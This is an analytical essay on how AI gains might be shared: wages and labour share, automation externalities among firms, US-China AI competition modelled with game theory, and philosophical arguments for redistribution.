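Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, if output grows enough. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this has been the usual pattern. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share (say from 60% to 59.4%) raises the average wage by about 2.4%. On that basis, the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. Better technology and more capital per worker explain most of the rest. They find an effect in the same direction in Japan and ten European countries, where labour's share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, and estimate that this rise held wage growth back by about 6%.

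The result depends on competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling the workers and machines doubles output). Autor and Kausik accept that their conclusion fails if companies use market power to lower labour's share. Suppose an hour of work produces $100 and labour's share is 60%, so the wage is $60. If automation cuts the share to 54% but raises output to $120, the wage rises to $64.80. If a firm that faces less competition cuts the share to 54% without raising output, the wage falls to $54.

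The size of the estimate is also open to some doubt. The formula compares dollars of capital directly with hours of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the answer. The American data also end in 2019, before firms had tools like ChatGPT. The paper is more convincing as a demonstration that a falling labour share needn't mean falling pay than as a forecast of how AI will affect wages.

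### How firms could all lose by automating

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a case in which workers and owners both lose, unlike a zero-sum conflict, in which owners would gain what workers lost. Workers are also customers, so when a firm lays people off, every firm they used to buy from loses sales. The firm that laid them off keeps all of the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost demand.

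Suppose ten identical firms each pay a worker $100 for a task that AI could do for $60. A worker who loses the task earns $20 elsewhere, so is left $80 short, and would have spent three-quarters of that $80 on the ten firms' products. Automating one task therefore costs the firms $60 in sales, or $6 each.

| | The firm that automates | The other nine firms | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm automates a task | +$34 | −$54 in total | −$80 |
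| All ten firms automate a task | −$20 | −$180 in total | −$800 in total |

When all ten automate, each saves $40 but loses $60 in sales. Each firm automates even though it can foresee this, because automating leaves it $34 better off than holding back, whatever its rivals do. An agreement to hold back would fail because each firm would gain by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse. A firm with no rivals would lose the whole $60 in sales, so it wouldn't automate.

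The example exaggerates the danger, because in it the lost sales exceed the saving. With the paper's illustrative figures, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, and some automation benefits the firms as a group. But in a market with very many firms, they still automate twice as much as would be best for the group.

Policies that people often propose for job losses don't necessarily change the firm's decision. The $34 gain from automating one more task would become:

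| Policy | Firm's gain from automating the task |
|---|---|
| No policy | $34 |
| UBI | $34 |
| 25% tax on profits | $25.50 |
| Charge of $54 per automated task | −$20 |

A UBI goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A proportional profit tax takes a quarter of the gain from automating, but the firm still keeps $25.50, so it still has a reason to automate. The $54 charge equals the sales the firm's rivals lose when it automates, so the firm faces the same $20 loss as the group would. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they do to others.

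Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still see a use for UBI, because it would support people's living standards. Money aimed at displaced workers can also reduce the problem itself. If retraining raised a displaced worker's recovered income from $20 to $60, the firms would lose only $30 in sales from automation, less than the $40 saving. The right charge would then fall to $27. Giving workers shares in their employers would also help, but only partly, because they wouldn't spend all of their dividends on these firms' products.

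### Would demand really collapse?

Albrecht thinks an economy-wide collapse of demand is very unlikely. He was responding to Citrini Research's fictional account of a 2028 crisis, published in February, rather than to *The AI Layoff Trap*, but much of his argument applies to both. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If it goes to owners instead of workers, they spend some and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as new data centres. Prices also fall when supply rises, which encourages people to buy more.

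Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend nothing on the firms' products, then relax this and find that owners' spending shrinks the problem. In the ten-firm example, that spending could never eliminate the problem, because owners save only $40 on a task that costs the firms $60 in sales. But the model covers only one industry, so a dollar that an owner spends on a yacht or a data centre counts as lost, even though it is income for whoever builds it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single industry understates the danger, because layoffs in other industries would reduce sales in this one too. Their model can't show which effect is larger.

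The model also measures losses in dollars. In its basic version, firms produce exactly as much as before and sell all of it at lower prices, so anyone who still has an income can buy more with it. The case for calling the outcome negative-sum is therefore weaker than it looks from the dollar losses alone.

Demand would collapse permanently only if owners stopped wanting more, and real owners have shown little sign of that. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where the owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income, and total demand is 200 items in an economy that could produce 10,000. The owners also have no reason to invest, because nobody would buy the extra output.

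A temporary slump is easier to imagine. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do. If governments and central banks don't react, automation can lower spending, investment and employment even as it raises productivity. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it.

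The central bank might struggle to do this alone. At first, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on wages, which make workers cheaper to hire and give them more to spend. They say policy may determine whether a slump happens, but they don't predict one.

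Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing their mechanism by checking whether profits fall in competitive industries that are laying off large numbers of people, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced to run this test yet, which fits the evidence so far that AI has caused no mass job losses.

### Can governments steer AI towards workers?

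Instead of compensating people afterwards, governments could try to change which AI tools companies build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue for tools that make human skills more valuable. (Autor also co-wrote the automation-paradox paper. The two positions are compatible, because automation can raise the average wage while ruining particular occupations.)

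They illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 a year in the United States. One imaginary tool uses a hard-hat camera to give instructions simple enough for an untrained person with a screwdriver to follow. Another analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, suggests tests and generates practice cases. Either would help an airline maintain its planes, but the first would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless, while the second would let mechanics do more with their training.

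Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types. Some make workers better at their existing tasks, some make machines better at theirs, some move tasks from workers to machines, and some let less expert people do expert work. The fifth type creates new tasks for people, and they think only this type is clearly good for workers. Fibre-optic cables and sensor-controlled heating, for example, gave electricians new and complicated systems to install.

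Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too few such tools because companies see more profit in automation, past investment keeps research on the same path, and many AI developers treat machines that surpass humans as the field's highest goal. They are more cautious in the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), where they write that these failures "may" lead to underinvestment. Their nine proposals include public investment in AI for healthcare and education, changes to the tax code, and legal protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI.

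The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker AI in advance. His *wtf is pro worker ai* points out that expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same ability may reduce that premium. Education does this too, yet nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers. An AI teaching aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let less qualified people do the job. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that millions of business decisions shape how technology affects jobs, which makes the result hard to plan.

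Gans is right that a government would often guess wrong about individual tools. He also asks for a clear account of what the market fails to price, and one possible answer is that firms reduce demand for each other's products. Governments have an easier task when they are the customer. A public school system that buys software has to choose a tool anyway, and it can ask for one that supports its teachers without predicting the future of the whole labour market.

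Better AI may be a bigger obstacle to steering technology in workers' favour than bad planning. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, partly because it is too unreliable to act alone. That argument weakens as AI agents complete more work unaided. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is most valuable where the social safety net works poorly. Its benefits grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but past a certain point they shrink, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Any remaining steering should then aim more at human wellbeing than at keeping workers productive.

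### Who thinks in zero-sum terms?

Many people expect to lose from AI. In a 2024 survey cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, 52% of American workers were worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Using AI didn't seem to reassure them, as 42% of those who used it at work thought it would reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The Pew Research Center also found in 2024 that 43% of American adults expected AI to harm them personally and 24% expected it to benefit them. Among AI experts, 15% expected harm and 76% expected a benefit.

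Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one group's gain generally comes from another's loss, which is different from expecting to lose your own job. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured this belief in a survey of about 20,400 US residents. They asked whether some people gain at others' expense in trade between countries and in relations between citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and income classes. People who saw one of these as zero-sum tended to see the others that way, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

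People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking gave more support to taxing the rich to help the poor, universal healthcare and affirmative action, and they wanted tighter limits on immigration. These differences also appeared within parties. Zero-sum Republicans were less opposed to redistribution than other Republicans, and zero-sum Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to want stricter immigration rules. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for other beliefs, such as whether success comes from luck or hard work.

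People's experiences seem to affect how zero-sum their thinking is. People whose families had moved up the income ladder were less zero-sum, while Black Americans, and people of any race with enslaved ancestors, were more zero-sum. In separate data from 72 countries, people who grew up during faster economic growth were also less zero-sum. If growth causes this difference, an AI boom that most people shared in might weaken one source of support for redistribution just as redistribution became cheaper. A boom that mostly enriched owners could strengthen that support.

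None of this shows that redistribution needs a zero-sum premise, because the survey only measures which beliefs tend to occur together. People can support the same policy for different reasons. Some may want the government to return money they think the rich took from the poor. Others may think the rich created new wealth but still favour sharing it, because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor family or because nobody knows in advance whose job AI will take.

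In the earlier example where AI triples output, workers' income rises from 60 to 90 and owners' from 40 to 210. Both groups are better off, so owners haven't gained at workers' expense. A voter could accept this and still want to move 30 from owners to workers, which would leave owners with 180, more than four times their income before AI.

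## Is competition over AI between states and companies zero-sum?

Competition over AI is zero-sum when rivals want something only one of them can have, such as military superiority. In most other areas, including trade, medicine and accident prevention, rivals can gain or lose together. The zero-sum part matters most if a lead in AI could give one country power over all the others.

### How a lead could become dominance

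Two rival countries can both grow richer from AI, but they can't both gain a military advantage over each other, because military power is relative. For example, a country that doubles the range of its missiles becomes more likely to win a war only if its rival doesn't do the same.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If a lead could be decisive, coming second would be a disaster however rich the loser became. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing in work for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds the same idea in the writing of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who refers to "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who refers to a "decisive economic and military advantage". A US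 congressional commission has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

A country might reach that position without attacking anyone, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Under full automation, though, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest. Davidson illustrates this with a formula:

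Output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and grows by 6% a year at first, while another starts at 40 and grows by 4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

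The smaller country's output nearly triples, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 2%. The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it is only a guide to the direction of change. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would pull ahead. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and he thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce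 more than half.

The leader would also have to manage without some of its suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade cutting every country's output by two-thirds. A country whose output then doubled every year would recover in less than two years, so he thinks its government might accept the loss. It could also cut its trade ties gradually.

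Davidson takes copying more seriously. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American AI companies would also have good reason to sell their services to German factories, which already have workers and machines and would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent that, Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer. A reader replying to Davidson on the forum LessWrong expects leaks and spying to stop once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets. Davidson tentatively thinks an American or Chinese bloc could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

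A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be very hard to catch up with.

Even a very large lead might not be decisive. Mateusz notes that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and judges that it failed in all three wars. China is far stronger than any of those opponents. A race could therefore end in something like the Cold War, with both sides better armed and neither safer. But Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm. A government that didn't care about that harm could dominate others with a smaller lead.

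The argument that a country can't risk taxing its AI companies is much stronger if a lead could be decisive than if the runner-up would only be somewhat less rich and influential.

### What American and Chinese officials have said

President Trump often describes AI as a race. In July 2025 he declared that America had started the race and would win it (Babic and Wong, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, 2026). In October 2026 he created a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

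Chinese officials publicly reject this description. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI and that "contest and rivalry" should not dominate it (Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026)). In September, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said that US-China relations should not be "a wrestle in which one either wins or loses". He accepted that the two countries might compete, but called for guardrails and brakes instead of an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

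Each side's statements serve its own interests. Talk of a race helps a president who wants support for American AI companies, and talk of cooperation helps a country that wants Washington to lift its limits on chip sales. The two governments' agreements are better evidence than their statements.

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi set up regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are very similar, but the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI".

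Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that common goals should come before competing interests. He hoped the two countries would warn each other of risks and compare how they test large models (Phoenix TV, *Bessent: US to consult China on "super intelligence"*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

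Afterwards Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). So far the two governments are cooperating cautiously on accidents while still fighting over chips.

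### Absolute and relative gains

A country makes an absolute gain if it becomes better off than it was, and a relative gain if it improves its position compared with a rival. The smaller economy in the growth example made a large absolute gain and a large relative loss.

Game theorists use tables of payoffs to show when rivals can cooperate. In the three games below, countries A and B each choose whether to hold back, by keeping to shared limits on AI, or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

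| What they choose | Zero-sum game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only A races | +2, −2 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B races | −2, +2 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the zero-sum game, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and they have nothing to gain from agreeing to stop.

Racing is also each country's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but each gets 1 when both could have had 3. An agreement not to race would help them both, but each would gain by breaking it, so they need a way to detect and punish cheating. The ten firms that automated against their common interest were in the same position.

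The stag hunt is based on a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. In an AI race with this structure, a country has no reason to cheat a partner that holds back, because it gets 4 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. But it may race if it doubts its partner, because a country that holds back while the other races gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

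The game also depends on what the countries care about. If both countries in the stag hunt cared only about relative gains, each would subtract the other's payoff from its own, which produces the zero-sum game in the table. But holding back together would still be worthwhile as long as each country subtracted less than half of the other's payoff.

Babic and Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue that AI is more like a stag hunt than a race. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy but that neither side can easily keep from the other. AI models have the opposite properties. A company can refuse to serve people, as OpenAI did with users in China, but one person's use of a model doesn't prevent anyone else's, and DeepSeek lets anybody download its models. The stag, or the reward for cooperating, is partly the profit from developing AI together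 and partly avoiding disastrous mistakes, such as overestimating a rival's threat and escalating in response.

Babic and Wong are convincing about accidents and trade. But just because many people can use the same model doesn't mean that countries can share a military advantage. If a country could gain dominance by racing while its rival held back, it would do better than under joint restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also fits chips less well than models, because a chip in a Chinese data centre isn't available to an American one. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, says US export controls have significantly slowed China's chipmaking. Babic and Wong reply that selling chips would make electronics cheaper for American households and keep other countries dependent on American technology.

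The United States and China probably face different strategic problems on different AI issues. Neither gains from an accident with the other's AI, so a channel for reporting incidents is close to a stag hunt. Limits on military AI look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### Would enormous growth weaken the motive to fight?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that rivals have less reason to fight over resources if they expect those resources to become far more plentiful. Suppose two countries each have half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and one country takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other country with 200 times as much as before.

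Drexler assumes that a country's utility, or how much it values what it has, grows logarithmically with its resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. A thousandfold increase is almost ten doublings. A country that took 90% of the enlarged total instead of half would gain less than one more doubling, and trying to take that much might start a war. Drexler summed this up as "greed brings risk" in a 2018 talk on the subject.

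To put numbers on the idea, suppose two states hold 50 each. If they cooperate, each ends up with 50,000. If they fight, the winner gets 100,000 and the loser is left with 50. A state should fight only if its chance of winning is higher than this:

(value of cooperating − value of losing) ÷ (value of winning − value of losing)

With logarithmic utility, the threshold is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(2,000), or about 91%. With linear utility, where each extra unit is worth as much as the last, it is 49,950 ÷ 99,950, or about 50%. A state that cares only about its share of the total also fights at anything above 50%.

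Changing the amount of growth changes the thresholds:

| Growth if they cooperate | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility | Only shares matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 times | 77% | 47% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million times | 95% | 50% | 50% |

These figures make fighting look more attractive than it would be if the war destroyed anything. If the war left the winner with 75,000 instead of 100,000, the threshold for a thousandfold expansion would rise to 94% with logarithmic utility and 67% with linear utility. The threshold would stay at 50% for a state that cared only about its share, since the winner would still have almost everything.

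How fast leaders expect growth to arrive also matters. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and a government that looked only one doubling ahead would face the first row of the table each time and be willing to fight at anything better than even odds. Drexler accepts that a series of small decisions is different from one large one. His argument requires leaders to understand the whole expansion before it happens, which may be difficult for politicians who face an election every few years.

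### Mistrust and the fear of moving second

Drexler compares fighting with a cooperative outcome that both sides can count on. In practice, a state that holds back may worry that its rival won't.

Suppose that whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. That is below 91%, so a state that trusted its rival would not attack. But if the rival attacks first, the state's chance of winning is 20%. With logarithmic utility and the payoffs above, the state does better to attack first if it thinks the rival is more than about 15% likely to attack. The rival can make the same calculation, so fear of an attack on one side gives the other side more reason to fear one too.

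A smaller first-mover advantage makes peace much more stable. If attacking first gave only a 60% chance of winning, a state could believe its rival was 60% likely to attack and still prefer to wait. This supports Drexler's proposal to build systems that can only defend. Such systems would let states escape the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive weapons look threatening to the other and lead it to arm too. But Drexler says little about what these systems would be, and without them the promise of abundance might not be enough to keep the peace.

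A race for a decisive strategic advantage would make these fears worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, which Mateusz cites, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will dominate everyone else, a rival that is falling behind has good reason to attack before the leader builds it. Both sides would also be tempted to cut corners on safety. A critic whom Mateusz quotes calls this a "suicide race", because if either side built an AI it couldn't control, both would lose.

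Agreements can reduce these fears only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping them. An inspector can count missile silos, but the promise in Shenzhen is hard to verify because a programmer could quickly change a weapon that waits for human approval into one that doesn't.

Even discussing the problem has been difficult. For talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

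### Compromise between parties that always want more

Drexler's argument also depends on states valuing each extra unit of resources less than the one before. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to doubt this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than a rival.

Wealth could make such wants more important. People tend to satisfy easily met wants first, and can then spend the rest of their money on wants that never run out. If governments behave the same way, the growth that raises the threshold for fighting to 91% might also make their utility closer to linear, which would bring the threshold back down to 50%. This is a serious problem for Drexler, though people's wants are only a rough guide to what governments do.

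MacAskill and Moorhouse still see great potential for compromise where parties want different things. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of future, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Parties can also share the same resources. For example, if one group values happiness and another values wisdom, they could build a society that is both very happy and very wise.

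States could make similar bargains if, say, one cared most about security near its borders and the other about access to markets. But a compromise achieves much less when both sides want unlimited amounts of the same thing. Two governments that each want to be the world's leading military power can't both succeed, however many resources there are to share.

Bargaining can also make things worse by allowing threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob would then have been better off never having met her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could, on many moral views, wipe out most of the value of the future. They also worry that if power ends up with a few people, the bargain would leave out everyone else's values.

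The timing of a deal also matters. People who mainly want things that are easily provided can get most of what they want from a bargain now, but once they are very rich they may want more of everything, which favours early agreements. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. These would solve much of the problem of trust, but they may arrive only after the race is over.

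### Rival AI companies

Competition for market share is zero-sum, but AI companies can all become more profitable as the market grows. Some also gain from a rival's success, as Google does from its investment in Anthropic. Customers benefit when rivals cut prices, and a company can go bankrupt without anyone being conquered, whereas few people benefit from a contest between armies.

Safety is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might win customers by testing a model less before releasing it, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested thoroughly. A government can change the payoffs for companies, for instance by fining those that skip the tests. No authority can do the same for the United States and China, so verification matters much more between them.

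The analogy with states is closer if one company could escape its government's control. Davidson calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines.

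Davidson puts the existing stock of that capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories able to reproduce themselves every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Davidson originally estimated, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion at that point, and a competitor might already have caught up with its AI. He has since said that faster doubling seems more plausible to him, because the company's AI might by then be well beyond AGI.

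A company would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse deals that spread its technology. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene, since factories on that scale could also make weapons. Davidson expects the company to respond by lobbying, fighting in court and making officials depend on its services. Even if the company had promised to share its profits, it would keep the power that comes with owning the factories.

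## What are the moral arguments for and against sharing the gains?

Nearly every moral theory supports keeping people out of destitution if AI takes away their livelihoods. Philosophers disagree much more about whether owners owe part of a growing surplus to people who already have enough. Economics can't settle this question. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates a fiscal threshold for sharing the gains, using a UBI as the benchmark, but relies on the moral premise that society should share some of them.

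### A dollar does more for the poor

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic version of this argument in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In outline:

1. An extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich person with similar tastes and needs.
2. Governments should do as much good as they can.
3. So governments should move money from rich to poor.

Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Taking $10,000 from someone with $1 million lowers that person's wellbeing by ln(1,000,000 ÷ 990,000), or 0.010 units. Giving it to someone with $20,000 adds ln(30,000 ÷ 20,000), or 0.405 units, about forty times as much. The transfer would do more good than harm even if all but $203 of the money were lost in the process, though a tax can also shrink the economy.

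If both incomes rose a hundredfold, moving $10,000 would still do about fifty times as much good as harm, but the recipient would gain only about an eightieth as much as before. The transfer would have to grow a hundredfold too to help the recipient as much as it does now.

The usual objection is that this argument counts only the total. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who must choose between a city, where their disabled child could get treatment, and a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish. Suppose the healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, while the disabled child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, so a strict utilitarian must choose it. One reply is to keep the first premise and change the second, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone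 worse off. That strengthens the case for helping the poor, which then no longer depends on their getting more out of each dollar.

### Rawls and the luck of owning machines

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat one person's loss and another's gain as if both happened within a single life. His alternative runs like this:

1. Fair rules are the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or place in society.
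2. People that ignorant would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom.
3. So they would accept inequality only if it made the worst-off group as well off as possible.

The conclusion is called the difference principle. In the invented example below, workers and owners are equally numerous, and heavier taxes discourage investment.

| Policy | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
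| No transfer | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Large transfer | 110 | 170 | 280 |
| Equal incomes | 95 | 95 | 190 |

Rawls would choose the large transfer. Equal incomes would leave workers with less, and he would accept owners' greater wealth because it helps keep workers at 110.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that ignorance is no reason to plan for the worst. Suppose a fourth policy gave workers 109 and owners 400. Rawls's principle rejects it because workers would get one unit less than under another policy, yet a person with an equal chance of being a worker or an owner might gladly take the gamble. Rawls answered that people behind the veil don't know the odds, have one life to live, and could face something intolerable if they lose. His answer is persuasive if the worst-off would be destitute, but much less so if 109 is a comfortable income, as it might be after years of rapid growth.

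Luck egalitarians, such as Ronald Dworkin, hold that bad luck should not leave one person poorer than another, though bad choices may. Whether AI replaces someone's occupation is mostly luck, and so is having parents who owned shares. A luck egalitarian would therefore want to even out the differences that result.

Full automation would strengthen the case for sharing under both theories. Today part of the income gap between two workers reflects longer hours or harder training, and luck egalitarians would not redistribute that part. If work no longer paid, that part would disappear. Rawls's main reason for allowing inequality, that people need rewards to work hard, would also no longer apply, although owners might still need a reason to invest.

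Choices about saving would remain. In the earlier example of two families, the one that reinvested more of its income was about four times as rich after fifty years. The people who saved chose that gap, but their grandchildren had no say in it. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) adds, however, that parents may quite properly favour their own children, so an inheritance isn't luck in the same way as a lottery win. An inheritance still looks like luck to a child who doesn't receive one.

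Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known objection in "What is the Point of Equality?" (1999). To separate luck from choice, officials would have to pry into people's lives and tell some of them that they were to blame, or that they were born with less ability. A translator, for example, would have to show that they could not have foreseen AI. A payment to everyone avoids this prying but also goes to people who chose badly. That drawback shrinks as automation spreads, because fewer incomes would depend on choices.

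### AI as a common inheritance

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument doesn't come only from the industry's opponents.) One of their five arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. AI depends on knowledge that earlier generations built up, and on the teachers, miners, taxpayers and others who keep research going today.
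2. Companies that actively profit from a joint effort owe a fair return to the people who sustain it.
3. Almost everyone contributes, and nobody can measure each person's part.
4. So the companies should make sure that everyone benefits.

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth was originally common property, so landowners owed everyone else a kind of rent. He proposed paying each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

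In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders applies Paine's argument about land to books, songs, journalism and computer code. He calls them a public resource more valuable than oil, and wants the public to receive half the stock of the largest AI companies. In his bill, according to The Next Web (2026), he also accuses a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people.

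These are two different arguments. If the companies stole the work, they owe the writers and artists who made it, and owe the most to those whose work they used most. If the work is a public resource, the companies owe the public even though they stole nothing. Only the second argument supports an equal dividend, and neither justifies a 50% share for the public.

Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, answered arguments like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, and you enjoy listening from your window. Nozick thought this did not oblige you to give up a day when your turn came, because people can't create an obligation by giving you a benefit you never asked for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the passive listener, collect public knowledge on an industrial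 scale and sell products made with it.

A harder problem is that training a model on a novel doesn't use the novel up, whereas Norway has less oil after selling a barrel. Plumbers also rely on inherited knowledge, and they pay for it through ordinary taxes. There is also no obvious way to work out the size of the debt. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 2000 that shared knowledge and institutions account for about 90% of income in rich countries. But if a model can't exist without both inherited knowledge and a company's engineers, the public and the company could each claim its full value.

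The argument is therefore a good reason to reject an owner's claim to everything, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much the public should receive. It does help in deciding how to divide that amount. Parfit notes that when a society distributes publicly owned goods that are easy to divide, we may reasonably treat equal shares as the default and ask for a reason before giving anyone more.

### Risks and losses people did not accept

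Someone who profits by endangering others without their consent owes them compensation, and arguably so does someone who profits by putting others out of work. One argument for sharing the gains is that AI companies do both and should therefore pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention dispersed risk as another reason for sharing, and the announcement of Sanders's bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, cites threats to jobs, privacy and mental health.

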